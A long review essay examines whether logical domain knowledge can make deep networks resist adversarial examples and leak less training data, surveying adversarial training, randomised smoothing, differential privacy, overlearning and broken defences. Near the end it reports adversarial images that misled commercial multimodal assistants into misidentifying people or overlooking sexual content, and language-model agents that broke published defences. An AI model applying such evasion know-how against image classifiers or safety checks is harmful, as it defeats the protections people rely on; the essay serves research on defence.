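# Whether logical domain knowledge can reduce adversarial and privacy vulnerabilities in deep learning

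## Adversarial examples, privacy leakage and the case for domain knowledge

A deep neural network is a computer model that learns a task from examples. Training adjusts its internal numbers, often millions of them, until most of its answers on the training data are correct. The network computes several layers of intermediate values between input and answer, and the values it computes for a particular input are called that input's representation. Networks of this kind sort road signs, read medical scans and screen files for malware. They have two well-documented weaknesses. An attacker can cause a wrong answer by changing an input too slightly for a person to notice, and can learn facts about the people in the training data by studying the finished model or its outputs.

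Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), placed adversarial examples and privacy leakage in a single threat model. It distinguishes attacks on integrity, which make a model produce outputs the attacker chooses, from attacks on confidentiality, which expose the model or its training data. Some researchers have since proposed domain knowledge as a remedy, meaning facts about the application, such as that pandas are furry, that people supply so the model doesn't have to learn them from its training examples. They hope that a model that has to respect such facts will be harder to fool and, in some versions of the idea, will also leak less information.

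### Adversarial examples

The best-known early adversarial example dates from 2013. *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2024) describes how researchers added faint noise to a photograph of a truck, and an image classifier that people considered excellent at the time labelled the result an ostrich. The picture looked unchanged to humans.

Suppose a classifier f gives an input x its correct label y, so that f(x) = y. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) attach to each input a set B of changes that the attacker may make. An adversarial example is then an input x + δ, with δ in B, for which f(x + δ) ≠ y. Usually B contains every change up to some size r, called the perturbation budget. Size can be measured by several distances. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single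 pixel, the ℓ2 distance is the straight-line length of the whole change, and the ℓ0 distance is the number of features changed. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) explain that an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 lets an attacker change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, a hundred pixels by 25 levels each, or a thousand by 8 each.

A budget of this kind is a rough proxy for the requirement that a person would still see the same thing, which is harder to define formally. Plainly visible black and white stickers on a road sign can fool a classifier, but a small ℓ∞ budget excludes them, even though a person would still recognize the sign.

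Researchers report two scores for a classifier. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that it labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly when an attacker can alter each one within the budget. Nobody can try every permitted change, so robust accuracy measured with a particular attack is an upper limit on the true figure, and a stronger attack may lower it. Certified robustness instead relies on a proof that, for a given input, no change within the budget can alter the classifier's answer.

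How strong an attack can be depends on what the attacker knows. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model's training data, architecture and settings, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows little or none of this and can at most send inputs and see the outputs. White-box attackers can compute directly which change to each pixel raises the model's error fastest. Black-box attackers have to estimate this from queries (recent methods typically need fewer than a thousand) or build a substitute model and attack that, because an altered image that fools the substitute often fools the target too.

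An adaptive attack is designed with the defence in mind. If a defence works by making the model's gradients useless to the usual attack, an attacker who knows this can replace the obstructing step with a smooth approximation and continue to use gradients. One team that NIST cites designed adaptive attacks against 13 published defences and got around all of them, and an earlier pair of researchers had bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Tests against only off-the-shelf attacks are therefore weak evidence that a defence works.

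### Membership and attribute inference

Privacy researchers define leakage through a game between the model's owner and an attacker, an approach taken from cryptography. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli et al., 2017) describes the membership version. The owner trains a model on a set of records drawn from some population, then tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the owner picks a record from the training set. If it lands tails, the owner draws a new record from the population. The attacker receives the record and access to the model, and must guess how the coin landed.

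An attacker with no information guesses correctly half the time, so Yeom and colleagues measure the improvement over that. They define the attacker's advantage as twice the probability of a correct guess, minus one, which equals the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, 500 with a member and 500 with a non-member, and the attacker answers "member" in 300 of the first group and 200 of the second. That makes 600 correct answers and an advantage of 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, or equally 0.6 − 0.4. An advantage of zero means the attacker has learned nothing about membership from the model, and one means every guess is correct.

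Revealing that someone's record was in a model's training set can disclose sensitive information, such as a diagnosis if a hospital trained the model only on patients with a particular infection. The simplest attack guesses that a record was in the training set if the model's error on it falls below a threshold, because models tend to fit their training examples better than new ones. Yeom and colleagues show that overfitting, a gap between performance on training data and on fresh data, is enough to make such attacks work. They also show that it isn't necessary, by constructing a training procedure that barely overfits but reveals membership exactly.

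*SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022), another systematization, compares the many versions of these games and points out that an attack may do no better than chance across a population and still succeed reliably against particular people. An attacker who is certain about five of the 500 members above, and tosses a coin for everyone else, has an advantage of only 0.005, even though the attack exposes those five people's membership. For this reason, many researchers prefer to report how many members an attack identifies at a very low rate of false alarms.

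In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a person's record and tries to infer a sensitive missing part, such as a genotype. Guessing the most common value may often be correct, so the baseline matters even more. Salem and colleagues divide the attacker's gain over the baseline by the largest gain possible. If 90% of people share a trait and an attacker is right 92% of the time, the advantage is (0.92 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90), again 0.2.

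The name covers two different harms. In the game above, the victim is someone in the training data, and the harm is measured by how much more the attacker learns about that person than about someone outside it. Other researchers use the same name for an attack on a new input. The attacker sees the input's representation, such as a face that a phone has encoded for an age-estimation service, and infers something from it that the service didn't need to know. The victim's data may not be in the training set at all. A defence can prevent one of these harms without reducing the other.

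### Defences that use no knowledge of the application

Adversarial training adds attacks to the lessons. Mądry and colleagues write it as a problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of E( max over δ in B of L(θ, x + δ, y) )

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, L for its error on one example and E for the average over the data. The inner part looks for the permitted change that raises the error most, and the outer part adjusts the parameters to keep the error low despite that change. The inner search uses projected gradient descent, which starts at a random point within the budget. It then repeatedly moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the error and pulls the result back inside the budget if it has strayed out. The network then trains on the altered image with its correct label. The method has held up better than most, but it takes a lot of computation, usually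 lowers clean accuracy, and prepares the network only for the set B that its designers chose. In 2017 the resulting network for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, classified 46% of images correctly under the strongest attack its makers tried.

Randomised smoothing gives a proof where adversarial training gives only experience. Rather than classify an image once, the smoothed classifier adds random Gaussian noise to it many times, runs an ordinary network on every noisy copy, and returns the commonest answer. A small malicious change barely shifts the cloud of noisy copies, so it can barely shift the vote. Cohen and colleagues turned the intuition into an exact guarantee. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the leading class wins with probability p₁ and the runner-up has probability p₂, then no change of ℓ2 length below

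R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1 the radius comes to about 0.64. In practice the defender estimates the probabilities from samples, so the certificate holds with very high probability and not with certainty. More noise buys a larger possible radius, at the price of images that the network finds harder to read.

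Differentially private training addresses the other weakness by limiting how much any one record can affect the model. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) modifies the ordinary training step. At each step, the algorithm draws a random group of examples and computes each one's gradient, the direction in which that example would push the parameters. It shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit, which caps each example's influence on the step. It then sums the gradients, adds Gaussian noise scaled to that limit, and uses the noisy average to update the parameters. The algorithm also tracks the total privacy loss over all the steps.

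The guarantee compares two training sets d and d′ that differ in a single record. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set O of possible outcomes,

Pr(M(d) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(d′) ∈ O) + δ.

(Here δ is a small probability that the guarantee fails, not the change to an image.) With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the presence of one person's record can make any outcome at most about 10.5% more likely. Yeom and colleagues prove that when δ = 0, a membership attacker's advantage cannot exceed e^ε − 1. This bound is strong at ε = 0.1 but meaningless above roughly 0.69, where it passes one, though later work has tightened it. In practice, ε can be much larger. According to NIST, the 2020 US census release used ε = 19.61, for which e^ε is more than 300 million. Large values are tempting because a model's accuracy generally falls as ε does. The guarantee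 also covers only the training records, so it does not protect someone whose face the phone encodes after training has ended.

These defences count as generic because they contain no facts about pandas, road signs or patients. Moving them to another application takes little more than a change of settings.

### Rules, degrees of truth and weights

Mumuni and Mumuni list the forms in which people have handed knowledge to networks: equations, graphs of related concepts, probabilities and symbolic logic. Logic dominates the work on robustness. Its building block is the predicate, a statement about an input that is true or false, such as IsPanda(x). A rule connects predicates. The rule

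IsPanda(x) ⇒ IsFurry(x)

reads "if x is a panda, then x is furry", and only one situation breaks it, a panda without fur. An animal that is furry and no panda is fine, and so is one that is neither. Other rules express hierarchy (every dog is an animal) or exclusion (nothing is both a panda and a dolphin).

Networks, however, output confidences, such as 0.9 for "panda" and 0.2 for "furry". The rule can be applied to these if truth comes in degrees. A common choice, due to the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, gives "if a then b" the truth value min(1, 1 − a + b), which here is 1 − 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.3. The shortfall from full truth, 0.7, is a constraint loss, which measures how badly the outputs break the rule. Training can reduce this loss, and a running system can treat a high value as a warning. *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers* (2020) builds on the second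 use.

 

That paper studies models that assign several labels to one input, and it uses known relations between the labels to flag incoherent predictions as possible signs of an attack.

Real rules have exceptions and detectors make mistakes, so a third option gives each rule a weight, which makes breaking it unlikely but not impossible. *CARE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) does this with a Markov logic network that connects a main classifier to detectors for attributes such as fur. To calculate the probability of a combination of truth values, the network adds up the weights of the rules that combination satisfies, raises e to that sum, and divides the result by the total over all combinations. If the panda rule is the only rule and has a weight of 2, three of the four combinations satisfy it and each scores e² ≈ 7.4. The fourth, a panda without fur, scores 1, so its probability is about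 4%. With a weight of 5, that probability drops to about 0.2%.

The detectors' confidences also enter as weights. If the panda detector gives 0.9, the fur detector gives 0.2 and the rule has weight 2, the combined probability of "panda" falls from 0.9 to about 0.74, while that of "furry" rises from 0.2 to about 0.53. Because the rule changes both probabilities, a sound fur detector can help correct a fooled panda detector, but the panda detector's error can also distort the combined result for "furry".

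### The proposal and its separate claims

In *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021) motivate their system by observing that a "human with knowledge is quite resilient against these attacks", and give the octagonal shape of a stop sign as an example of such knowledge. They add that adaptive attacks have beaten many existing defences, certified defences cover only a small radius, and models trained to resist one type of attack typically do not resist others. In CARE, Zhang and colleagues write that networks lack logical reasoning and that this "may be one main root cause" of the vulnerability. Mumuni and Mumuni also criticise conventional defences for being unable to detect illogical predictions.

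The comparison is only suggestive. People resist faint pixel noise, but it is far from clear that they do so by reasoning about fur or octagons; their eyes may simply be insensitive to it. Zhang and colleagues hedge accordingly. Their argument for the remedy differs from their diagnosis and is easier to test. If several detectors have to agree under known rules, an attacker who fools the main classifier must also fool other detectors, and the false answers must be consistent with each other under those rules.

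The privacy half of the proposal rests on a separate argument, that representations hold more information than the task needs and that both adversarial and privacy attackers can exploit the surplus. The combined case therefore depends on several claims that can each be wrong independently of the others.

Excess information in learned features may be a common cause of adversarial vulnerability and privacy leakage. For every task examined in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (2024), the learned features revealed more to an attacker about at least one sensitive attribute than the task label would have. Whether this excess causes the harm is disputed. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) rejects what it describes as the prevailing theory, that training data leak because representations depend too heavily on them, and attributes the leakage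 to features that are not robust to adversarial changes. That explanation would still link the two vulnerabilities, but not through the amount of information. A joint remedy may also require a compromise. *Learning Robust and Privacy-Preserving Representations via Information Theory* (Zhang, Noorbakhsh and colleagues, 2024) tries to protect one representation against both adversarial examples and attribute inference, and derives an inherent trade-off between robustness and attribute privacy.

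Another claim is that generic defences are limited in principle. A list of broken defences does not establish this, since the next one might hold, but proofs come closer. Cohen and colleagues show that their certified radius is the largest possible for anyone who knows only how often the underlying network gives each answer under noise. Certifying a larger radius requires more information, but that information could be about the network's internals rather than the domain. The result therefore limits one generic method but leaves open whether domain knowledge would overcome that limit.

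The most important claim in practice is that added knowledge helps even against an attacker who knows it too. Rules about pandas and road signs are public, and a white-box attacker also knows the detectors and the weights. That attacker will look for a wrong answer that breaks no rule. The rule that pandas are furry offers no protection against an attack that makes the classifier label a panda as a brown bear, because bears are also furry. The rule may help a great deal if the attacker wants the label "dolphin", provided that the fur detector cannot be fooled in the same way. Differential privacy is a useful standard of comparison because, as Abadi and colleagues note, its guarantee holds whatever side information the attacker has. A rule-based defence deserves similar confidence only if it withstands adaptive attacks that target the classifier, the detectors and the rules together.

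## Whether networks learn more than the task needs

The idea that surplus information causes both adversarial and privacy vulnerabilities is appealing partly because "surplus" is vague. A network trained to tell men from women in photographs might also encode each person's race, retain traces of particular training photographs, or rely on faint pixel patterns that no person would use. Each of these could be called learning too much, but a network can have one without the others.

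### Extra information, memory and fragility

Mutual information helps to separate what the task needs from what else the network learns. I(a; b) is the average number of bits by which knowing b reduces the uncertainty about a, and it is zero when the two are unrelated. If men and women are equally common in the photographs, the gender label y carries one bit, and a representation z that determines the label has I(z; y) = 1. Suppose z also determines which of four equally common racial groups the person belongs to, and that this attribute s is unrelated to gender. Then I(z; s) = 2. The representation therefore holds at least three bits about the photograph x, although the task needs only one, and the extra information compromises the privacy of the person in the photograph.

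Memory is information about the training set. In the membership game, let m be the result of the owner's coin toss and g the attacker's guess. If the attacker is right 60% of the time for both members and non-members, I(m; g) is about 0.03 bits. A program that outputs every photograph unchanged has the largest possible I(z; x) but no memory of training records, because it had no training records. A model that outputs only a label can still reveal membership if it is always right about its training photographs and often wrong about new ones.

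Fragility depends on how far a small change to x can move a pattern and how heavily the network relies on that pattern, not on an amount of information, so I(z; x) doesn't measure it. Suppose a faint pattern points to the right label in 90% of photographs, which gives it about 0.53 bits of information about the label. If an attacker reverses the pattern in every photograph with an invisible change, it points to the right label only 10% of the time. It still carries 0.53 bits, because inverting its prediction would give the right label 90% of the time. But a network that learned to rely on the pattern in ordinary photographs now gets 90% of its answers wrong.

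### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that such patterns are common in ordinary image collections and that networks use them because they work. They define a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number, such as how furry it looks. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image:

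E( min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ) > 0.

They call a useful feature non-robust if it fails this condition. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it does not favor a feature such as fur over a fragile pattern that predicts equally well.

Their main experiment trains a network on images that look mislabelled. They take a photograph of a dog, for example, and change it imperceptibly until a standard network classifies it as a cat. They then add it to a new training set with the label "cat", and do the same for every other photograph. They train a second network from scratch on this set and test it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. If the changes merely exploited quirks of the first network, the second should learn nothing useful about real cats.

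The second network learned enough to classify 63.3% of the normal CIFAR-10 test images correctly when the false labels were picked at random, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and 10% for guessing. On Restricted ImageNet, a reduced version of a larger photograph collection, its accuracy was 87.9%, compared with 96.6% after ordinary training. A harder version of the experiment assigned the false labels by a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog a cat. A network that learned to call dog-shaped things cats would then misclassify the dogs in the normal test images, but accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on Restricted ImageNet.

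Two published replies narrowed the conclusion. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the changes also add faint traces of robust features. A simple classifier restricted to provably robust features reached 23.5% after training on the random-label images, so fragile features need not account for all of that result. (Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but the original paper reports 63.3% for CIFAR-10, which makes the share larger.) On the fixed-scheme images the same classifier reached only 6.81%, worse than guessing, so the 43.7% result from those images is safer evidence.

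Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that fool one network while ten others still recognise the original class. Only 0.8% of them fooled a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% of standard adversarial examples. In Nakkiran's repeat of the fixed-scheme experiment, training on standard adversarial examples gave 23.7% accuracy on normal test images, while training on the new kind gave 2.5%.

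Nakkiran also describes an artificial task in which a network learns to tell black squares from white ones, with 10% of the training labels wrong. A classifier for this task could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on a scale from −1 to 1. But when a network was trained until it fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 was enough to change its output on almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust. In this toy example, memorising wrong labels caused the fragility, so memorisation and fragility can share a cause.

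*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) accepts that some adversarial examples are bugs, but claims that fixing the bugs will not remove the rest. The evidence supports this weaker claim, which is enough to cast doubt on the diagnosis that networks learn more than the task needs. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) points out that the features behind the remaining examples help predict labels on natural data and are not just products of overfitting. A person would not need these features, but a network whose only task is to get labels right loses accuracy without them.

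A more recent paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025), attributes adversarial vulnerability to how networks store features. It starts from the hypothesis that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its inner values, and packs in more features than the space has dimensions. The directions then overlap, so activating one feature slightly activates others. Suppose 100 features each overlap with "furry" by 0.05. If an attacker raises each of them by 0.1, each adds only 0.005 to "furry", but together they add 0.5. On ordinary images, few features are active at once, so the interference stays small.

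Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and reconstruct them. Networks that packed features more densely were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training made the packing less dense. They could not directly change the packing in ResNet18, a standard image network, so they could test only whether robust training affects it. They measured the packing indirectly, by the error of a second network trained to reconstruct ResNet18's internal values from a few features at a time. This error was lower for the robust versions. They suggest that the mislabelled-image result arises because the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features.

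If they are right, the surplus diagnosis may be partly correct, though for a different reason. Dropping features could make a network more robust by leaving more room for the others, whether or not the task needs the dropped features.

### Overlearning and attempts to censor it

The evidence that networks learn extra information about the input is more direct. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, trained networks to predict one label and then tested whether their representations revealed another. In these tests, the attacker sees only the target input's representation, such as a phone's encoding of a face. The attacker passes other inputs, labelled with the sensitive attribute, through the same network and trains a small second network to predict the attribute from their representations. Song and Shmatikov use the term "overlearning" to mean that a network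 learns attributes its training task doesn't require.

The table shows the percentage of new inputs for which the second network recovered the attribute. "Guess" always picks the most common value, and the last two columns show results after attempts to remove the attribute.

| Trained to predict | Probed for | Guess | Uncensored | Opponent | Information penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from a face | Race | 42.5 | 62.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
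| Gender from a face | Identity | 1.4 | 33.7 | 30.2 | 10.6 |
| Indoor or outdoor scene | Type of scene | 1.4 | 31.0 | 12.6 | 2.3 |
| Age of a tweet's author | Identity of the author | 6.9 | 38.5 | 34.3 | not reported |

Knowing whether a scene is indoors can at most double the chance of guessing its type, so the label itself explains little of the 31%. Memory of training records doesn't explain the results for race either. When Song and Shmatikov trained the gender network on faces of a single race, its representations of new faces still revealed race about 61% to 62% of the time, so the network had learned something general about faces. They also found that the early layers of a gender network and a race network compute very similar features, and they suspect there may be no set of features that accurately reveals a person's gender without also revealing their race.

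The two attempts at removal, which they call censoring, work during training. One adds an opponent, a network that tries to read s from z, and rewards the main network for making it fail. The other tries to maximise

I(z; y) − β·I(z; x) − λ·I(z; s),

which keeps information about the label, penalises information about the input in general and penalises the sensitive attribute in particular. The numbers β and λ set the strength of the penalties. Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a large network, so training uses an approximation.

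Censoring with an opponent barely changed accuracy at predicting gender, but an attacker could still recover race more accurately than by guessing. The attacker could also partly undo the censoring by learning to translate the censored representation into one that resembles an uncensored network's. This brought recovery of race back to 59.4% and raised recovery of identity to about 40%, higher than before any censoring. On tweets, censoring with an opponent lowered accuracy on the main task by 18 percentage points and recovery of the author by only four.

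Song and Shmatikov conclude that censoring cannot suppress overlearned information, but in their results for scenes, the information penalty cut recovery from 31.0% to 2.3%, close to guessing, while accuracy on the main task fell only from 91.4% to 89.8%. Translation raised recovery to at most 3.1%. Whether censoring works seems to depend on how closely the two tasks share their features. Censoring also requires a list of attributes to hide and examples of them in the training data, so it cannot protect an attribute that nobody thought to list.

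Overlearning and the 2024 study of least-privilege learning both fit the surplus diagnosis well, but overlearning concerns new inputs. Attribute inference against people in the training data can instead rely on information the task needs. In *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025) varied how strongly a sensitive attribute, such as marital status, correlated with the output, such as income, and trained a model on each version of the data. Over most of the range, two standard attacks became more accurate as the correlation grew. The attacks exploited an association that the model had to learn to predict income well, so removing surplus information would leave that association in place.

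### Adversarial training and membership leakage

*Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models* (Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues, 2018) traces membership leakage to the unique influence that a training record has on the model. The attacker trains many reference models without the record, measures their confidence on it, and checks whether the target model's confidence falls outside that range. In models that were not overfitted, Long and colleagues found 16 of 20,000 handwritten digits whose presence in the training data the attack could detect with 93% precision in 74% of the models. Regularisation, the usual treatment for overfitting, did not reliably protect such records. They add that some of this influence is useful, because an unusual record can help the model predict other unusual cases.

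Adversarial training offers a way to test whether memory and fragility have a common cause, since it pushes a network away from fragile features. If both came from one surplus, membership leakage should fall too. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, found that it usually rose. (Their lead author is Liwei Song, not the Congzheng Song of the overlearning study.)

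The study tested six defences on up to three image collections. Three of the defences train on attacked images and three on a provable worst case. The study applied the simple threshold attack to the network's confidence in the correct label, using the threshold that made the attack most accurate. It also tried a version that first perturbs the image adversarially, which works because a defended network's answers tend to be more stable near its training images than near others.

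On CIFAR-10, an attacker trying to identify training images had an advantage of 14.86% against an undefended network and 51.34% against one trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues. The defended network withstood adversarial perturbations on 96% of its training images but only 47% of the test images, and the attacker could use that gap to tell which images were in the training set. Training the network to withstand larger perturbations increased the leakage. With perturbation limits of 2, 4 and 8 brightness levels out of 255, the best attack guessed membership correctly 66.5%, 72.4% and 75.7% of the time.

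The provable defences gave mixed results. One of them raised the advantage from 11.70% to 52.10% on a collection of face photographs. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, none of the three increased it, but those networks also fitted their training images poorly. Song and colleagues then used one provable defence to train a small network on a fifth of the CIFAR-10 images, few enough for it to fit. The attack's accuracy rose from 71.5% without the defence to up to 78.5% with it. Leakage seems to come from fitting a region around each training image closely, so robustness does not have to cause it. The figures date from 2019 and are averages, so we cannot tell from them how many members an attacker could identify with few false alarms.

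These results do not fit easily with the more recent proposal, in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, that training data leak through non-robust features. If that explained membership inference, adversarial training should have reduced the leakage. The proposal may apply only to other forms of leakage, or the network's closer fit to the training images may outweigh any privacy it gains by giving up non-robust features.

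### Networks that ignore what matters

A network can also use less information than the task needs. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built an image classifier that can run backwards and reconstruct its input exactly from its final values. They divided those values into the class scores z_s, which decide the answer, and the remainder z_n, which the classifier ignores. Because the network discards nothing before this point,

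I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s).

The last term is the information about the correct label that the ignored values contain and the scores lack. Ordinary training increases I(y; z_s), but once the scores predict the training labels well, it creates no pressure to move the remaining information into the scores.

Jacobsen and colleagues combined a network's class scores for one photograph with the values it ignored when classifying another, then ran the network backwards to produce an image. The image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same scores as the first for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. A gradient-based version of the attack produced the same failure in an ordinary network that cannot run backwards.

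They then added a single pixel to each image in a set of handwritten digits, with its position indicating the digit. A standard network made no errors in training but misread 73.8% of the test images when they left the pixel out. When they used background textures as the clue instead and shuffled them at test time, the error was 87.8%. A revised objective that penalises label information in z_n cut the invertible network's error from 57.1% to 34.7% in the pixel test, and from 73.7% to 60.0% in the texture test.

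These networks ignored the shape of the digit, which was the point of the task. A penalty on I(z; x) would not correct that, since the pixel encodes the label very compactly. Adversarial training may not correct it either, and can make this kind of error more likely, as Jacobsen found in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019).

### What this predicts about adding rules

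Logical rules don't remove surplus information, so they would be an odd remedy if it were the whole problem. They may increase I(z; x), because a system has to represent fur as well as pandas to apply the rule that pandas are furry.

Whether the rule helps against fragile features depends on what the fur detector has learned. Ordinary training lets the detector use any pattern that predicts fur. If most of the furry animals in its training photographs are pandas, it may rely on the same fragile patterns as the panda detector. One small change to an image could then make both detectors wrongly answer no, which would still satisfy the rule. The rule is more promising if the fur detector uses different features, or ones that an attacker cannot easily change. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that robust and interpretable models will need "human priors" in their training, but the prior they analyze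 is the set of small changes that adversarial training guards against, rather than domain knowledge such as facts about animals.

Logical rules look more promising for networks that ignore relevant features. A rule that an 8 has two closed loops can encourage a network to represent loops, even when a planted pixel already reveals the digit. But because the pixel also reveals whether the loops are present, a loop detector trained on the same images could rely on the pixel, satisfy the rule every time and fail when the pixel is removed. Preventing this requires examples in which the pixel and the shape disagree, or a detector that cannot use the pixel.

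The diagnosis gives little reason to expect rules to improve privacy. A rule about gender does not remove race from a representation, and rules about people may require the network to detect attributes that should stay private. Membership leakage depends on how much individual records influence the model. Rules might reduce that influence where they replace something the model would otherwise learn from a few records, and the case for causal features rests on a similar hope. Rules might also increase it if satisfying them on the training examples makes the model fit those examples more closely than others, as adversarial training did.

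## Why one defence may not serve every application

Using domain knowledge means writing it down again for each application, whereas a generic defence needs little more than new settings. The extra work makes sense only if generic defences have shortcomings that further research on them will not fix. They do fall short today, but it is harder to settle whether these shortcomings are unavoidable, and the answer differs between robustness and privacy.

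### Current results and broken defences

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary classifiers. The table shows the most robust model in each category as of July 2026, with accuracies in percent. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes instead of ten.

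| Images | Budget | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy of best ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.3 | 93.6 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 87.3 | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 44.8 | 75.1 | 96.1 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.1 | 78.8 | 91.0 |

Adversarial training has improved substantially since 2017, when the figure in the first row was 46%. But the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, and robustness still lowers clean accuracy. Comparing robust models with the best ordinary classifiers overstates this loss, because those classifiers also have better designs. Bunzel compared robust ImageNet models with ordinary networks of the same design and found an average gap of 8.5 points.

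More computing power alone is unlikely to solve the problem. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained networks of many sizes on up to 100 million artificial images each and extrapolated from the results. They predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will rise slowly and level off near 90%. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors then available. The forecast is based on 2024 training methods, and a better method could overturn it.

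The weakness also affects products. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, altered images to fool publicly available image encoders, using a basic attack that is about a decade old. The same images then misled GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2. In hundreds of attempts to make models misidentify people or overlook sexual content, success rates ranged from 22% to 100%. Newer models have since replaced these, but the attack required no access to the models' internals.

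Many defences that once looked stronger than adversarial training have failed. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) bypassed ten detection methods, many of which missed adversarial examples even when the attacker did not know which detector was in use. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) fully broke six of nine newer defences and partly broke a seventh. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around all 13 defences they examined.

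In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, a 2026 study, an AI agent reading web-shop pages was 40.0% accurate under attack when it first compressed the images as JPEGs. Its accuracy fell to 8.3% when the attacker accounted for the compression. Adding random noise instead gave 39.6% accuracy, which fell to 12.1% when the attacker accounted for the noise.

Adaptive attacks used to require an expert's time, which may be why so many designers skipped them. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked language models to break published defences unaided. Their agent broke 13% of the real defences, and a stronger model broke 21%. Language models have improved greatly since then, so designers can probably automate much of this testing now.

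Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe even the "toy" problem of small, bounded changes to an input as "largely unsolved to this day". That is a fair reading of the record, but only a theoretical argument could show that the problem cannot be solved.

### The right response to a change depends on the task

Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity*. If someone changes "I am happy" to "I am sad", a program that detects emotion should change its answer, but a program that identifies sentence structure should not. Any measure of distance that ignores the task puts the two sentences equally far apart for both programs, so a defence cannot use that distance alone to determine whether the answer should stay the same.

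Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, show that the same difficulty arises within a single task. Let O(x) be the label that people would give to an image x. The smallest change that turns it into something else has size

ε*(x) = min{ ‖δ‖ : O(x + δ) ≠ O(x) },

leaving aside changes that make the image unrecognisable. Usually there are also larger changes that leave the label alone. One of their examples is a photograph of a goldfinch. Replacing the bird with a pineapple is a change of ℓ2 length 19, and random noise of the same length is barely visible.

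If a defence keeps the classifier's answer constant up to a distance of 20, it resists the noise but must also label the pineapple a goldfinch. If the defence stops at 18, the classifier can recognise the pineapple, but noise of length 19 may change its answer. Tramèr and colleagues call the first kind of error excessive invariance and the second excessive sensitivity. A fixed budget has to allow one or the other wherever the distance doesn't match human judgement.

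A better distance would help, but constructing a perfect one is as hard as solving the original task. A perfect distance would place every goldfinch closer to every other goldfinch than to anything else, so any new image could be labelled correctly by finding the nearest labelled example. This difficulty applies to experts as well as to generic methods, although experts may be able to supply a useful approximation.

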